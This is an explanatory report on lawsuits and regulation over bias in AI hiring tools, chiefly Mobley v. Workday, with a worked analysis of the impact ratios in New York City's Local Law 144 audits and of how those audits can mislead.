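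The EEOC's case against iTutorGroup, often cited as the first US settlement over discrimination by AI, concerned age limits that had allegedly been written into the software rather than learned from data, so better training data could not have fixed them. The company hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC alleged in 2022 that it had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and had turned away more than 200 qualified people. One applicant noticed after running what was in effect a paired test, applying twice with different birth dates and getting an interview only with the later one. iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing and settled for $365,000 in 2023.

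### The claims against Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is a lawsuit against a software vendor rather than an employer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with depression and anxiety, sued Workday in a federal court in California in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and that employers rejected him every time. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, some rejections came outside business hours or within an hour of his application. Fisher Phillips' *AI Workplace Screener Faces Bias Lawsuit* reports his claim that the software could have inferred his race from his historically Black college, his age from his graduation year, and his mental disability from personality tests.

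The number of rejections is weaker evidence than it looks. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) gives the plaintiffs' figures for 2024, which come from a Workday witness: more than 356 million applications and more than 27 million job offers. If each of 100 applications had that average chance of an offer, independently of the others, the chance of getting none would be

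(1 − 27/356)^100 ≈ 0.0004

or about 1 in 2,600. But among a million people who each sent 100 applications, nearly 400 would have this record without any discrimination. Many more would have it if they applied for very competitive jobs or jobs that didn't suit them. The speed of the rejections is better evidence that software was involved, though an employer's own simple rule, such as a required licence, could also reject someone within minutes.

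The plaintiffs also allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces, which would let it copy past hiring preferences. Workday disputes this, saying that its tools look only at job qualifications and that its customers decide whom to reject. If the tools only compare the skills in a résumé with those in a job advertisement, past hiring decisions affect the score less directly. A skills match can still disadvantage a group, for example if older applicants describe the same skills in different words.

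### Can a vendor be liable?

Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it. Her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) allowed the disparate-impact claims on race, age and disability to continue. It dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency.

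The claims survived because Workday could be an "agent", a party that acts on an employer's behalf. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* explains that Lin relied on an earlier decision about employers that delegate their traditional functions. Rejecting applicants is such a function. Mobley had alleged that the software took part in decisions by recommending some applicants and rejecting others, rather than just applying employers' criteria.

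At this stage a judge asks whether the allegations would break the law if they were true. Lin therefore didn't decide whether Workday had acted as an agent or whether its software had harmed anyone. The ruling still matters to applicants, because someone who could sue only employers would need a separate case against each one, and each employer might have too few applicants to reveal a modest bias.

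### The age collective

Mobley then asked to bring the age claim on behalf of others. Under the federal age-discrimination statute, this is a collective action, which people must opt in to. Lin gave preliminary approval on 16 May 2025, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). The collective covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020.

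Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the standard for this approval a low bar. Lin compared it to plausibility, and the only immediate effect of approval is that potential members receive a notice. When Workday objected that it doesn't recommend applicants, Lin pointed to its Candidate Skills Match, which reports an applicant's fit for a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday also argued that employers use its features differently and that applicants have different qualifications. Lin replied that whether the system disadvantages people over 40 is a question common to everyone in the group.

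Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a law firm's review, objects that most of the opinion refers to an "AI recommendation system" without defining it. The criticism is fair because evidence of bias in one feature wouldn't establish bias in another that works differently. In July 2025 Lin nevertheless added features from HiredScore, which Workday had bought in 2024. She left the differences between the products for a later stage, when both sides would have evidence.

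### The rulings of 2026

In March 2026 Workday argued that the age statute lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. Lin disagreed. Heather Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, treats the argument as weak, but two federal appeals courts, in Chicago and Atlanta, had already accepted it in other cases, though their decisions don't bind a court in California. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July the judge refused to let Workday appeal on this point immediately. A higher court could still end the age claim without considering whether the software is biased.

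Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, report that on 29 May Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler let Workday withhold its bias-testing data from the plaintiffs. The company's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege covered them. Workday's public statements that it tests for bias did not waive the privilege. Beeler also refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' data on applicants, because she found that Workday did not control that data. She did order it to produce government filings about its own workforce, since Workday uses the same tools.

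Workday says it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they don't harm protected groups. That may be true, but the plaintiffs can't check the claim against the test results. The ruling also encourages other companies to put their lawyers in charge of bias tests. Companies may then test more freely, because bad results are less likely to be used against them in court, but the public will learn less from the tests.

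On 22 June Lin rejected most of Workday's attempt to remove recent additions to the lawsuit. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she held California's discrimination law could apply to applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly ran the screening from its California headquarters. She also let a disability claim continue. According to HR Dive, the plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, alleges that the software screened her out through signs such as medical leave. Lin dismissed a race claim by an Asian American plaintiff on procedural grounds. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, add that she struck out a new theory based on Workday's hiring of its own staff. By then the case also included claims of sex discrimination.

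### The motion to break up the collective

The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to represent nationwide classes of applicants. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes both filings. Workday mainly argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of these people. Customers choose whether to switch the features on, and some don't. Jean Marbella's *AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims* (2026), for example, reports that Baltimore officials said the city uses Workday but not its AI résumé screening.

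Workday also compared the employers named in the plaintiffs' declarations. It says 112 of them had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 had not, yet applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both groups. This is a reasonable argument against blaming the software for every rejection, but it can't rule out a moderate bias. If the software cut an older applicant's chance of an offer from 7% to 5%, rejections would rise only from 93% to 95%. That difference would be hard to see in declarations from people who joined the case because employers had rejected them.

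A better test would compare the success rates of older and younger applicants at employers that had the features on with those at employers that had them off. Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained for the case contain no ages, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. If this is accurate, the age claim has a serious weakness, since the plaintiffs must eventually show both a disparity and its cause. Graduation years might serve as a proxy for age if enough applications include them.

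Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members can still sue individually, but few are likely to do so over a single job application. As of early December 2026, no court had ruled on whether Workday's tools discriminate.

### What Local Law 144 makes employers compute

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required some employers to publish the kind of figures that the plaintiffs in *Mobley* lack. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs in the city only if an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

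For a tool that selects people, the auditor computes each group's selection rate and impact ratio. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The calculation covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations such as Black women. The city's rules include a sample report with these figures:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
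| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48.0% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47.0% | 0.98 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |

The ratio for Black men is (95/226) ÷ (215/412) = 0.805. A comparison of men with women would not show this gap. If the tool had selected one fewer Black man, the ratio would have fallen to 0.797, below four-fifths. That would have no automatic consequence under Local Law 144, which sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the figure might help someone sue under another law.

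Comparing scores at the median can also make a tool look fairer than it is in practice, because the same gap in scores usually gives a lower impact ratio when fewer people are selected. An employer that interviews only the highest scorers could therefore publish a higher impact ratio than its own decisions produce.

The audits leave out age, disability and looks. A tool with iTutorGroup's alleged age limits could select applicants at almost equal rates by race and sex, and the published summary would not show the limits.

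### Few audits and little enforcement

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law, because the rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole or most heavily weighted factor, or can overrule a human decision. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools meet that test, and outsiders can't easily check. An employer with a poor ratio has a strong reason to decide that its tool isn't covered, so the tools in published reports probably have better ratios than hiring tools in general.

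The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had received only two complaints about such tools in two years. Operators at the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the test calls made by the comptroller's staff. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Jordan Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that the department has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

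The fines are modest for a large employer. Mills gives a maximum of $500 for the first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day counts as a separate violation. A full year of unlawful use would cost at most about $546,500.

### How an audit can mislead

The company under audit usually chooses the auditor, pays for the work and supplies the data. New York's rules bar auditors who helped develop or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but they let the company pay the auditor an ordinary fee. An auditor who wants repeat business therefore has a reason to agree to examine only a narrow question.

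HireVue's case shows how narrow an audit can be. When the company announced the end of its facial analysis, it also publicised a favourable outside audit. Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, objected that the audit covered only assessments for people early in their careers, and that HireVue's publicity made it sound broader. The audit may have been honest, but it didn't cover facial analysis, the feature that had drawn the complaints.

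Pooled data can mislead even an auditor with no conflict of interest. Local Law 144 lets employers rely on an audit that combines several employers' records, provided that they contributed their own data or have never used the tool. In this invented example, two employers use the same tool:

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employer 1 | 200 of 400 (50%) | 210 of 600 (35%) | 0.70 |
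| Employer 2 | 120 of 600 (20%) | 14 of 100 (14%) | 0.70 |
| Both together | 320 of 1,000 (32%) | 224 of 700 (32%) | 1.00 |

Both employers fail the four-fifths rule, but their combined ratio is perfect because most of the Black applicants applied to the employer that accepts more people. Two employers that each accept racial groups at equal rates can also look discriminatory when their figures are combined. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports Stanford research warning that a hiring tool can pass an audit of its overall results and still systematically screen out Black applicants. Separate figures for each employer and type of job would reveal the problem, though small employers may have too few applicants for the figures to be reliable.

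### Duties in the EU and other US states

Other recent laws rely more on risk management, record-keeping and notices than on published ratios.

| Law | Main duties for hiring tools | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Developers must manage risks, examine training data for bias and make human oversight possible. Employers must oversee the system and tell candidates about it. | Originally due on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to December 2027 at the latest. |
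| Colorado | The 2024 act required reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. | Legislators delayed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it with SB 26-189, signed on 14 May 2026. |
| California, employment rules | Existing discrimination law covers automated systems. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years, and courts may consider whether they tested for bias. | In force since 1 October 2025 |
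| California, privacy rules | Many larger businesses must notify people before using automated tools for significant decisions and, with exceptions, let them opt out. | From 1 January 2027 |
| Connecticut SB 5 | An employer can't defend itself by saying that it used an automated tool. | Since 1 October 2026, with fuller notice duties from 1 October 2027 |

Colorado's 2024 act never took effect because the legislature replaced it before its delayed start date. Mills describes the state's law as imposing a duty of reasonable care but doesn't separate the old text from the new, so readers can't tell from that account how much of the duty survives.

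Under Connecticut's rule, employers lose an excuse but don't have to test for bias. The state's human rights commission may take an employer's bias tests into account, but good results don't guarantee protection. Employers there therefore have a reason to test, though unlike employers in New York City, they don't have to publish impact ratios. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, according to Mills.

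Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines extend the ban to recruitment, so an employer in the EU couldn't use software to judge from a candidate's face whether they seemed enthusiastic. A system that scored beauty wouldn't necessarily fall under this ban, but it would count as high-risk if an employer used it to evaluate candidates.

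### Why the law rarely protects looks

Most discrimination laws list the traits they protect, and attractiveness is seldom one of them. An employer in most of the United States can lawfully reject someone for being plain, unless the decision also amounts to discrimination by race, sex, age or disability. The meta-analysis mentioned earlier found that human employers discriminate by looks.

Legislators have some practical reasons for leaving looks out of discrimination law. Attractiveness is a matter of degree, people disagree about it, and few would want to prove in court that they are unattractive. People can also change part of their appearance, such as their clothes, and employers argue that looks matter in some jobs. In *The Beauty Bias* (2010), the legal scholar Deborah Rhode replies that customers' preferences were once an excuse for racial discrimination too. She also found that the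 few places that ban appearance discrimination had not been flooded with complaints. This is fairly good evidence that such laws don't lead to endless litigation, although complaints may also be few because victims rarely know why an employer rejected them.

Some jurisdictions prohibit discrimination based on appearance, but their laws vary in scope. France protects physical appearance, and the Australian state of Victoria protects "physical features". Washington, D.C., covers personal appearance, while Michigan covers height and weight. New York City added height and weight in November 2023, but the audits required by its Local Law 144 still don't include them. British law treats severe disfigurement as a disability.

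Even where the law bans discrimination based on looks, an auditor would struggle to compute an impact ratio for attractiveness. Applicants can state their race and sex, but somebody else would have to rate their faces, and those ratings would vary with the raters' preferences. A paired test avoids most of this difficulty. An auditor could submit the same video interview with and without a beauty filter and see whether the score changes.
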